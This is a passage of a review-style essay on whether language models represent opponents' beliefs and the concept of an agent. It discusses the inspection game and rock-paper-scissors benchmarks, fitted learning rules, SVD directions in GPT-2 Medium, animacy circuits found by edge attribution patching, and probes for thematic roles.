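One objection is that random play is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that random play guards against the worst possible opponent but gives up easy wins against the actual one. They also accept that prediction may be enough when a model only advises a human decision-maker, so "broken" fairly describes only benchmarks used to judge how a model will act.

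The size of the gap is also open to question, because a program trained to continue text will predict another rock after fifty in a row without understanding the player. At all three sizes of LLaMA-2, the version without chat training predicted better and played worse than the chat version. These models may have had little understanding of the opponent to act on. By contrast, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to reason at length, had a regret of only 0.07 but predicted just 63.7% of the moves. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a tit-for-tat opponent, which responds to the other player's last move.

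The functional measure is also limited because a high score in a game, like a high score on stories, doesn't show how the player got it. The simple learning program had less regret than nearly all the language models, although it represents nobody's beliefs and keeps a table of which moves worked well after which earlier moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by what it achieves. Newer benchmarks such as *EnactToM* (2026) extend the functional approach to embodied agents.

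### The inspection game

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer how players made their choices from the pattern of those choices. They compared 2,099 language model runs with the play of 251 people in two games.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer does not, and nothing otherwise. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked how often the employee worked, so it would soon learn to inspect an employee who always shirked. It also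 accounted for how its own moves affected the employee's expectations.

Most of the language models played under two prompts. The first was a plain request for a move. The second, called Social Chain-of-Thought, instructed the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5 played only under the plain prompt because it already reasons before answering.

People earned about 27.3 points per round. GPT-5 earned 26.6, which was not significantly different. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. Asking for a prediction raised their scores to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as people.

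A player who tosses a coin matches the employer's move half the time, whatever the employer does, and earns 25 points. So people and GPT-5 were only slightly better than chance, prompted DeepSeek was at chance, and prompted Gemini was below it. The models' predictions of the employer's moves fit this pattern, with GPT-4.1 better than chance, DeepSeek no better, and Gemini worse. Much of the benefit of the prompt may therefore have come from getting the models to work more often. Under the plain prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, which made them easy to catch.

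### Working out a strategy from choices

Psychologists often infer a player's strategy by writing candidate learning rules as equations and testing which best predicts the player's choices. Sohail and colleagues fitted three such rules to choices in the inspection game.

The simplest is reinforcement learning. The player raises or lowers the value of an action according to what it has earned, and ignores the employer. The next rule, fictitious play, tracks how often the employer inspects. If *P* is the player's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect, it changes after each round like this:

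new *P* = *P* + *η* × (*outcome* − *P*)

The outcome is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. The learning rate *η* sets how far one round moves the estimate. The advantage of working over shirking is then 50 − 100*P* points, so the player should work when *P* is below 0.5. Real players are not perfectly consistent, so the rule turns *P* into a probability of working:

probability of working = 1 / (1 + e^(−15*β*(2 − 4*P*)))

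A higher *β* makes the choice more consistent. The table shows three rounds with a starting estimate of 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2. The employer's moves are invented.

| Round | *P* before the round | Probability of working | Employer's move | *P* after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | does not inspect | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 14% | does not inspect | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 4% | inspects | 0.53 |

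In the first round, for example, the estimate rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. After two rounds without an inspection, the player almost certainly shirks, and a single inspection moves it most of the way back to being indifferent between shirking and working.

The third rule, influence play, adds the player's effect on the employer:

new *P* = *P* + *η* × (*outcome* − *P*) + *κ* × (*own action* − *expected action*)

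The player's own action is 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The expected action is the probability that the player thinks the employer had assigned to the player working. Suppose the player shirked in round 3 when the employer had expected work with probability 0.4, and *κ* is 0.1. The extra term is 0.1 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.04. The employer has seen more shirking than it expected, so it will be more likely to inspect. The estimate falls from 0.53 to 0.49, and the player now leans toward working. Sohail and colleagues call fictitious play first-order mentalizing because it involves a belief about the opponent. Influence play is second-order because it involves a belief about the opponent's beliefs.

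The researchers fitted each rule to each group's choices and compared how well it predicted rounds left out of the fit. They included a fourth candidate that works with a fixed probability and learns nothing. Influence play predicted best for people, for GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when prompted to predict. Fictitious play predicted best for DeepSeek with that prompt. Under the plain prompt, reinforcement learning predicted best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no learning rule predicted Gemini's choices better than the fixed probability.

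The best of several rules may still be poor, so the researchers ran each winning rule by itself, using its own simulated choices as input. The table compares the results with what the players did.

| Player | Winning rule | Worked: actual / simulated | Switched from last choice: actual / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |
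| GPT-4.1, prompted | influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
| Gemini, prompted | influence play | 23% / 26% | 22% / 29% |
| DeepSeek, prompted | fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | reinforcement learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
| DeepSeek, plain | reinforcement learning | 1% / 66% | 0.4% / 7% |

The last two rows are failures, because a rule that predicts working in 66% of rounds does not describe a model that works in 1%. These models shirked almost every time before the prompt, so it is misleading to say that the prompt moved them from reinforcement learning to a more sophisticated strategy. Influence play passes on every measure for people and for prompted GPT-4.1, but it underestimates how often GPT-5 switches. The researchers also compared payoffs, with a tolerance of five percentage points in the share of rounds won. That tolerance is lenient, because GPT-5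 won 53% of its rounds and a player who tossed a coin would have passed.

The second-order label is hardest to justify for prompted Gemini. Influence play fitted its choices far better than the fixed probability did, yet Gemini predicted the employer worse than chance. Both results can hold because a player can have mistaken beliefs about another mind, but a good fit is therefore weak evidence that the player understands its opponent.

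The comparison also does not exclude a simpler explanation, that players just have a habit of alternating between working and shirking. Influence play can imitate this habit because it makes shirking more attractive after working, and working more attractive after shirking. None of the other three candidates can, so influence play could win for that reason alone. There is some separate evidence that people do try to influence the opponent. When Hsieh and colleagues asked their participants about their strategies, many reported doing so. To test the language models, researchers could add a fifth candidate, fictitious play with a tendency to alternate, and see whether influence play still wins.

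### Levels of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors

The second game used opponents of fixed reasoning depth. A level-0 player sticks to the moves it has played most often. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is at level 0 and plays the move that beats the opponent's usual move. A level-2 player assumes it faces a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose Anne usually plays rock. At level 1, Sally expects rock and plays paper. If Anne is at level 2, she expects paper and plays scissors. To beat scissors, Sally must reason at level 3 and play rock.

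Each language model played 40 rounds against an opponent at level 0, 1 or 2, while people played 40 rounds against each of the three. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z for the language models, because they favour some of the usual names over others. GPT-5 scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher than people overall and outscored them against every opponent. Its score rose slightly as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction first did not change its overall score, though its score then fell less as the opponents became more sophisticated.

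Sohail and colleagues used CHASE, a model from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, to estimate how deeply the players reasoned. In this model, a player keeps revising its belief about the opponent's level and responds accordingly. According to this analysis, GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one level above its opponent, whichever opponent it faced, while people clearly did so only against level 0. The analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted player had no dominant belief about the opponent's level. Players who were more often one level above their opponent did not earn significantly more.

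The levels are also easy to imitate because the game has only three moves. In the example, Sally's level-3 answer to Anne's habit of playing rock is rock, because each step moves one place round the cycle and three steps return to the start. A player who copied the opponent's most common move would make the same choice without thinking about anyone's beliefs. To beat all three opponents, the player would also need to notice which simple rule was working, but this takes trial and error, not necessarily a theory of the opponent's mind.

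Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, give a reason to take this alternative seriously. They compared language models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 kinds of bot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against bots with fixed patterns, and found the patterns sooner. Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predicted each player's moves, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score.

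The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs counted which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. None represented the opponent as thinking about the player, so all were at level 1. On this account, the newer models keep better records of the opponent's habits but don't have deeper beliefs about its mind. That doesn't refute the result for GPT-5, since most of these bots followed patterns that a level-1 player can exploit. But it shows that a language model can outplay people without recursive reasoning.

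### What a fitted strategy describes

Both groups use the word "mechanistic", which can mislead. Wang and colleagues call their programs mechanistic hypotheses but explicitly do not claim to have found how the players really decide. Sohail and colleagues write of uncovering latent mechanisms, but also say that a mechanistic explanation is impossible for the closed models they tested. Both groups have only moves as evidence. A rule that fits those moves describes a strategy that would produce them, but a network could produce the same moves in another way.

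Sohail and colleagues set three of the four models to give their most likely answer each time, and runs of the same model came out nearly identical. Fifty runs of GPT-4.1 are closer to one participant measured fifty times than to fifty participants. People with a higher *κ* switched more and earned more, as the theory predicts, but the language models varied too little for the same check to mean much.

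Games also require abilities other than inferring mental states. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* points out that a player's beliefs about others are hard to separate from its pursuit of reward. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) separated the two in people. Participants played against artificial opponents that modelled them, believing in some games that they were playing another person and in others that they were gambling. They beat the sophisticated opponents when they thought they were playing a person, and lost when they thought they were gambling. This difference is hard to explain if people were only tracking rewards. Researchers could easily change the description of the opponent in the same way in an AI model's prompt.

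### Variables to look for inside a network

The fitted rules are still useful to researchers with access to a network's internals, because they assign a number to a belief about the opponent in every round. For the inspection game, these numbers include the estimated probability *P* that the employer will not inspect, the player's surprise at the employer's last move, and what the player thinks the employer expects. For rock-paper-scissors, they include the probability that the opponent is at each level. A researcher could have an open model play one of these games, compute the values from its choices, and train probes to read them from its activations. Researchers who study whether a model pursues goals also decode its beliefs, to judge whether its actions make sense given those beliefs.

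*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a search of this kind for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 70B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features resembled the value of each action and the error in predicting reward. Manipulating them changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, so they were more than a by-product. Running such a search doesn't require assuming that a network learns by the equations of reinforcement learning, since the search can also find nothing.

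Neuroscientists took the same step with the inspection game. According to *The social brain*, Hampton and colleagues found brain regions whose activity tracked the variables of influence play, including a region at the front of the medial prefrontal cortex. Hsieh and colleagues then tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. These patients earned as much as healthy people and had a similar *κ*, but took longer to decide. Other regions may have compensated, but evidently a region's activity can track a variable even when the computation doesn't depend on that region. This is the reason to follow a successful probe of a language model with ablation or patching.

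The search would have to allow for a difference between brains and these models. In fictitious play, the player carries an estimate from round to round. But Sohail and colleagues gave the language models the last ten rounds as text in each prompt, and with *η* = 0.3 those rounds account for 97% of the estimate. A network could therefore recompute the estimate each round instead of updating it. It might also encode only the employer's last move, which is closely related to *P*. Comparing histories that end in the same move but differ earlier would show whether the network encodes *P* or only that move.

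If a direction in the activations seems to carry *P*, steering along it should make the model shirk more and make it more likely to say, when asked, that the employer will not inspect. If steering changed only the model's move, the direction would more likely be a preference for shirking than a belief about the employer. If it changed only the prediction, researchers would have found inside the network the same gap between prediction and play that Riemer and colleagues found in behaviour.

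## Searching a network for the concept of an agent

A model's belief about its opponent changes from round to round, so researchers have to look for it in the activations while the model plays. A general concept of an agent should be more permanent. If a network has one, the weights, which are numbers fixed by training, may contain traces of it, and researchers could look for these traces without giving the model any text.

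### Singular directions in GPT-2 Medium

An anonymous team tried this in *Discovering Agency Features as Latent Space Directions in LLMs via SVD* (2023), which they wrote over a weekend for the Agency Challenge, a competition run by the AI safety organisation Apart Research. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers and about 345 million parameters. In each layer, they examined the matrix through which the MLP reads the residual stream.

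Their method was singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix *W* as a product of three others:

*W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and so are the columns of *U*. Σ is zero except along its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. For an input vector *x*, this gives

*Wx* = σ₁(*v*₁·*x*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*x*)*u*₂ + …

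Each term takes the component of *x* along one direction *v*, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along *u*. If *x* has a component of 0.5 along *v*₁ and σ₁ is 3, the first term adds 1.5 along *u*₁ to the output. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same idea to attention heads. A head reads from one direction and writes to the direction paired with it, and the singular value gives the strength of the link.

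In GPT-2 Medium, *x* is a residual-stream vector with 1,024 entries, so each *v* is a direction in the stream that the MLP responds to. To turn a direction into words, the team multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to score every token. The 15 highest-scoring tokens became that direction's word list. This step assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as at the output, which may not be true.

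The team took the 30 strongest directions in each of the 24 layers, for a total of 720. Earlier work had used GPT-3 to check whether each direction's word list had a recognisable theme, and it had found one in 618 of them. The team then used GPT-4 to identify which of these lists were about agents. To keep the prompt simple, they defined an agent as a living being, and they generally required 30% of the words, or five out of 15, to name one. Seventy-eight lists qualified, or 12.6% of the lists with a theme and 10.8% of all the directions.

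One list they highlight, from layer 13, includes five words that name living beings: "leaders", "clown", "bully", "boy" and "bullies". The other ten are "fight", "fighting", "humiliated", "terror", "mourn", "talks", "accused", "disillusion", "prison" and the fragment "disgr". GPT-3 had described the theme as conflict. The team suggested that the model might understand that bullies cause terror by fighting, but acknowledged having no evidence of causation. A simpler explanation is that these words tend to appear in the same kinds of text. The list also reaches five only by counting "bully" and "bullies" separately, although both can be verbs.

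Other lists are more convincing. One from layer 3 includes "philosopher", "writer", "builder", "creator" and "strategist". But this looks like a direction for creative occupations, and a model could have many directions for kinds of people without having one for agents in general.

### What 78 directions can show

It is hard to tell whether 78 is a large number, because the team did not estimate how many lists would qualify by chance. If one word in ten named a living being and the words in a list were independent, about 1% of lists would contain five or more such words. If the share were one in five, about 16% would, which is more than the team found. In real lists the words are not independent, because words on one topic cluster together. The team's example was a direction about health, which might have "doctor" and "nurse" among its top words only because many people work in health. A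 fairer comparison would apply the same rule to tools, foods or places. If about 78 lists also named at least five tools, the result for agents would not be unusual.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses a different kind of chance baseline, the singular values expected of a random matrix. It compares these with the singular values of trained language models and treats differences as places where training has stored something. A similar baseline for word lists would show how often agents appear when the network has learned nothing about them.

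The choice of directions is also somewhat arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves *W* unchanged, so every direction has a second word list at its opposite end, and the team used only one end. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the matrix can mix their directions together. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* notes that several studies had assumed without sound justification that singular vectors correspond to the features a model uses. It then shows that they often should in attention heads, which the Agency Challenge team had left out because so many GPT-4 calls would have cost too much. Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies it to MLP weights, and *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one head or MLP.

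More basically, the team did not test whether GPT-2 uses any of the 78 directions. They could have removed one from the weights and checked whether the model became worse at sentences about people but not about furniture. They proposed such edits as future work, along with causal tracing on Kosinski's theory-of-mind prompts, which they compared to brain imaging of people thinking about what others believe. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt part of the input, then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which bring back the right answer. Kosinski found that even models with several billion parameters solved almost none of his tasks, so GPT-2 Medium would have been a poor subject, with few right answers to trace.

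The definition of an agent also changed. The team first defined agency as an entity's capacity to affect its environment, which would include machines and storms, but the prompt for GPT-4 excluded both. One list from layer 20 contains "operatives", "adversaries" and "engineers" alongside "machine" and "systems", and GPT-4 did not count the words for machines as agents. So the 78 directions are at most evidence about words usually associated with animacy.

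Labels can be misleading even when they contain the right word. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features found inside models, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "agency". It responds to the words "agency" and "agencies", so it would presumably respond to the phrase "travel agency". *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) uses "agency axis" for a direction that affects how the model itself behaves when it works as an agent.

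### Objects that come to life

The word lists also treat animacy as a fixed property of a word. But in a cartoon or fairy tale, an oar can cry and a peanut can fall in love, and a reader has to treat them as characters throughout the story. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) tested whether language models do this, using ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, the largest with about 30 billion parameters.

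Hanna and colleagues took their stories from experiments on people. In one, a nurse comforts an oar that has been in a boating accident, and a control version replaces the oar with a sailor. The original researchers had measured the N400, a brain response that grows when a word does not fit its context. Hanna and colleagues measured surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a word the model gives probability *p*, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. In all the models, surprisal was much higher for the oar than for the sailor at the first mention, but far lower for both later on. In people, the difference had disappeared by the third mention, a result that only the largest models matched.

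A model could do well here just by copying, since a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. A second set of stories avoided this problem by ending with an adjective. After a story about a diamond that likes to eat erasers and sing songs, all the models rated "foolish", on average, as a likelier description of the diamond than "valuable". Without the story, they rated "valuable" as likelier. Even so, a model could have predicted "foolish" from the rest of the story without using the word "diamond", because anyone who eats erasers is likely to be called foolish.

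Hanna and colleagues therefore wrote 10,000 prompts with only one clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after a version about a person, such as "The woman began to". Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*A*‖*O*) = Σ *A*(*w*) log(*A*(*w*) / *O*(*w*))

Here *A*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* after the sentence about a person, *O*(*w*) is its probability after the sentence about the talking chair, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the predictions are identical, and it grows as they diverge.

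Adding the verb moved every model's predictions toward those for a person. In the OPT models, and less clearly in the LLaMA models, predictions for the talking chair ended up closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary chair. The models adapted better to some objects than to others. "The kilt commented and started to" led to words like "walk" and "laugh", but the top prediction after "The telephone sighed and began to" was still "ring".

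The telephone example shows that the noun still matters, but the chair's results could come mostly from the verb, because "spoke and began to" usually introduces something a person does, whatever the subject. Hanna and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot show how the models adapt. If a model does mark this particular chair as animate, the mark must be in the activations it computes for this sentence. A search of the weights would not find it, because the weights are the same in every story.

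### A circuit for people and natural causes

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for the components that make a model expect an animate noun. They used minimal pairs such as these:

- "The victim was examined by the"
- "The victim was blinded by the"

The first should lead a model to expect a person, such as a doctor, and the second a thing or an event, such as an explosion. Both missing nouns do something to the victim, so both are agents in the loose linguistic sense, as the wind is when it opens a window. The pairs therefore vary animacy while keeping the thematic role roughly the same, whereas a contrast between an active teacher and a stone varies both.

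GPT-5.4 proposed the vocabulary in ten groups, including buildings, vehicles, food and clothing. Each group had 20 nouns for the thing acted on, ten verbs that suggest a person and ten that suggest an inanimate cause, which yielded 20,000 pairs in total. Punzo and colleagues checked the vocabulary by hand and had another model filter out implausible sentences. They kept the 9,532 pairs in which all four models they studied treated the noun and the verb as single tokens. The models were Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have about three or four billion parameters each, and the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

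These sentences have no single right continuation. The researchers therefore scored each one by comparing two large sets of nouns, with between 400 and 450 in each set:

score = average logit of person nouns − average logit of inanimate nouns

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A positive result means the model favors nouns for people. Averaging over hundreds of nouns keeps any one noun from deciding the result, as "captain" might after "The ship was maneuvered by the".

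The next step was to find out which connections in the network produce this score. The residual stream allows every component to pass information to every later one, and each of these connections is an edge. Qwen 3 4B has about 690,000 of them. Patching them one at a time would be very slow, so Punzo and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every edge from a small number of runs:

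estimated effect = (*z′* − *z*)·*g*

For a given edge, *z* is the output of the sending component on the "examined" sentence, and *z′* is its output on the "blinded" sentence. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss (the score with its sign reversed) changes with the input to the receiving component. Suppose these vectors had only two entries, the output changed by (0.5, −1), and *g* were (0.4, −0.1). The estimate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.3, meaning that replacing the output on this edge would lower the score by about 0.3.

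A gradient gives the slope at only one point, so the estimate can be badly wrong. If the score is flat near *z* but drops steeply further on, an important edge will look irrelevant. Punzo and colleagues used a version with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two activations.

### How faithful the circuit is

The estimates gave a ranking of edges, and the researchers tested it with actual patching. They ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but replaced the activations on the top-ranked edges with those from the "examined" sentence. If these edges carry the information about animacy, the model should now expect a person. The measure is called faithfulness:

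faithfulness = (*patched* − *blinded*) / (*examined* − *blinded*)

Each term is a score. Suppose the full model scores 1.5 on "examined" and −0.5 on "blinded", and patching raises the second score to 1.2. Faithfulness is then (1.2 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.85, so the chosen edges account for 85% of the difference in score between the two sentences. The researchers tried circuits of increasing size and kept the smallest one with an average faithfulness of at least 0.85.

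| Model | Pairs the model got right | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of the full model without the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 |

The circuit takes up 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Qwen's circuit still has more edges than the circuits in GPT-2 and Gemma, so Punzo and colleagues' description of it as much smaller than the rest is true only as a proportion. The word "circuit" may also suggest something more compact than what they found. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit includes 109 of the 158 components (144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output). The researchers call the animacy circuits larger and more spread out than the known circuits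 for tasks such as comparing numbers or recalling capital cities.

The ranking is not arbitrary. Random edge sets of the same size recovered almost none of the behaviour, and their faithfulness was at least 85 percentage points lower. When the researchers repeated the search with different samples of sentences, they found mostly the same edges.

### What the 20 most important edges carry

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, because the model may have another way of doing the same thing. Punzo and colleagues therefore ran the full model on the "examined" sentences and gave the top-ranked edges their values from the "blinded" sentences. Changing only 20 edges nearly eliminated the difference between the two kinds of sentence in every model. No other set of 20 they tried had nearly as large an effect, and the most damaging alternative left faithfulness at 0.58.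 They also removed the circuit and repeated the search in the rest of the network, but found no backup circuit.

This is strong evidence that the 20 edges matter for these sentences, but weaker evidence that they have anything to do with animacy. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, so all the information that separates them enters the network there. One of the most important edges runs from the input to the MLP in the first layer. Giving that edge its value from the other sentence effectively feeds the MLP the other verb, which would probably disrupt any task that depends on the verb. The researchers could check whether the same 20 edges matter for pairs of verbs that differ in some other way, such as "cooked" and "painted".

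The analysis of the components also suggests that much of the distinction comes from the vocabulary. The two kinds of verb were already clearly separated in the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model had computed anything from the context. Later MLPs contributed most directly to the final preference for people or things. Attention heads attended to much the same words in both sentences, so they seem to have mainly moved information about the verb forward. In Llama, one early head at "by" attended to the verb, and a later head at the final "the" attended to "by".

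So the models may start from something like a list of verbs that describe what people do. This would be a sensible way to handle such sentences, but it is much simpler than recognising that a particular peanut has come to life. The list may also not be about people. In the examples given to GPT-5.4, the verbs for people include "rescued", "treated", "designed" and "inspected", and those for inanimate causes include "crushed", "shattered", "flooded" and "destroyed". A direction that separated careful work from damage would sort most of these correctly. "The victim was insulted by the" would be a useful test, because insults are harmful but come from people. "The garden was watered by the" would also be useful, because either a person or the rain could come next.

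### The half that the models got right

The first column of the table shows that each model got only about half of the pairs right. A pair counted as right if the model's score was positive on the sentence that suggests a person and negative on the other. Punzo and colleagues followed standard practice and used only the pairs that a model got right to find and test its circuits.

It makes sense to exclude sentences where the model does not show the behaviour, because it would be odd to look for the behaviour's cause there. Also, faithfulness divides by the difference between the two scores, so it means little when that difference is close to zero. Passing half the time is a respectable result. If the two signs were random and independent, a model would pass 25% of the time. A model that ignored the verb would pass even less often, because it would give both sentences almost the same score.

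But the verb may still have had an effect in a pair that the model failed. Trott and colleagues found with false-belief stories that a model can respond to a change and still give the same answer both times. For example, a model that scored 0.9 on "examined" and 0.2 on "blinded" would fail. In some of the excluded pairs, the model may use the same circuit but also have a constant preference for one set of nouns. In others, the circuit may not work at all. The published results are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

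The excluded pairs could also have helped to show what the circuit represents. One of Millière and Buckner's conditions for a representation is that it can be wrong and cause the model to make a mistake. If a model predicted "storm" after "The bridge was inspected by the", the researchers could check whether the circuit had treated "inspected" as a verb for inanimate causes. Such an error would support their interpretation more than another correct answer would. The researchers repeated the search on the 3,076 pairs that all four models got right and found similar circuits. This makes it less likely that each circuit depends on that model's selection of sentences, but it leaves out even more of the errors.

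### Changing the sentences and the answers

If the circuits handle animacy in general, they should also work on other sentences. Punzo and colleagues tested this with three changes. First, they took new beginnings, such as "Amanda was respected by some", from BLiMP, a set of test sentences for grammar. Second, they kept their own sentences but removed the final "the" and compared names of people with names of places, organisations, products and works. Third, they combined both changes. The table shows how often the full model and its circuit preferred the right kind of noun.

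| Model | New sentences: full model / circuit | Names: full model / circuit | Both changes: full model / circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85% / 95% | 100% / 69% | 86% / 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% / 70% | 100% / 83% | 84% / 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% / 91% | 100% / 89% | 94% / 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% / 33% | 100% / 79% | 94% / 52% |

The researchers again kept only the pairs that each model got right, so the full models automatically scored 100% on names. The circuits did fairly well on that test, but their scores collapsed when both the sentences and the answers changed. Since the full models still did well, they must have been using something that the circuits left out.

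The BLiMP sentences all call for an animate noun, so a circuit that always favored people would score 100%. This may be why GPT-2's circuit did better than GPT-2 itself. The circuit's 5% in the last column is too low to come from guessing, and suggests that it favored inanimate names almost regardless of the sentence. The test with names is more informative because it includes sentences that call for something inanimate as well.

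When the researchers ran a new search on the sentences with names, they found circuits that partly overlapped with the old ones. Llama's new circuit needed only 1,358 edges, compared with 16,806 for the old one, and 1,272 of the 1,358 were in both. So the size of a circuit depends a good deal on which nouns the researchers use to measure the behaviour, and the figure of 16,806 edges does not measure the size of Llama's concept of animacy.

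Punzo and colleagues think they have found a robust circuit for this kind of sentence, but not the only circuit for animacy. They restricted their animate nouns to people, so the results do not cover animals. They also did not test objects that a story brings to life. Hanna's talking chair would be a natural next case, because the verb suggests a living subject but the noun names an inanimate object.

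### Who did what to whom

The animacy experiments keep the role the same and vary the kind of thing that fills it. To study roles, researchers can instead vary the role and keep the kind of thing the same, using sentences in which either of two people could have performed the action. A model that tracks thematic roles should identify the lawyer as the agent in both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer".

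In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) prompted models to identify agents. Their examples include "This author writes easily" and "This passage writes easily", which have the same grammar, although the author does the writing and the passage is what gets written. In one experiment, they gave models single nouns to label as "agent" or "patient" and compared the results with people's ratings of how likely each noun was to be an agent. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.94 for the strongest version of GPT-3 but only 0.39 for GPT-2 Medium. The Agency Challenge team found its 78 directions in GPT-2 Medium, so those directions evidently did not enable the model to tell reliably which nouns tend to be agents, or at least not in a way it could use to answer the question.

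Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, think that such questions can be unfair, because a model may track roles without understanding the word "agent". They examined the activations of four models instead: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. For each of 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", they measured how similar the model's activations were to those for two variations:

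- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning but different grammar
- "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar but the opposite meaning

In all four models, the sentence with the opposite meaning was more similar to the original. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the other sentence more similar. This shows that grammar affects the models' activations more than roles do, but the activations may still contain information about roles. The models use the activations at the end of a sentence to predict what comes next, which depends on many features of the text.

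A second experiment therefore looked for the information anywhere in the activations. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 grammatical structures so that classifiers could not rely on simple word-order cues. They trained classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver or had them swapped, then tested the classifiers on structures left out of training. Most results were below 60%, where chance was 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures. A classifier that depends so much on grammar has probably not found a general representation of who did what.

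Classifiers based on attention heads, which used only how strongly the words in a sentence attended to each other, gave a much clearer result. The best head in BERT, the fifth in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy, and its accuracy was nearly the same however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most of the structures, whether the giver was the grammatical subject or came at the end after "by". For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar, though they were asked about similarity, not roles.

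This differs from Punzo and colleagues' finding for animacy, where the heads attended to the same words in both kinds of sentence but moved different information. Models may handle the two senses of "agent" differently, with animacy in the content of the activations and roles partly in the pattern of attention. The comparison is only suggestive, because Denning and colleagues analysed attention only in BERT, which lets each word attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The models in the animacy study do not allow this.

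Denning and colleagues also did not test whether BERT uses this head. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that many of BERT's heads do the same job, and that switching some off can improve its performance, so removing one head might change nothing. A better test would redirect the attention of several such heads from the giver to the receiver, then check whether BERT fills in a later blank as if the receiver had given the milk.

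## Reading characters' beliefs and emotions from activations

A model can keep track of who gave what to whom without representing anyone's beliefs. To pass a false-belief test, it also has to distinguish what a character believes from what is true in the story. Researchers have looked for both kinds of information in models' activations, mostly with probes, and more recently they have looked for characters' emotions.

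### Noor's milk pitcher

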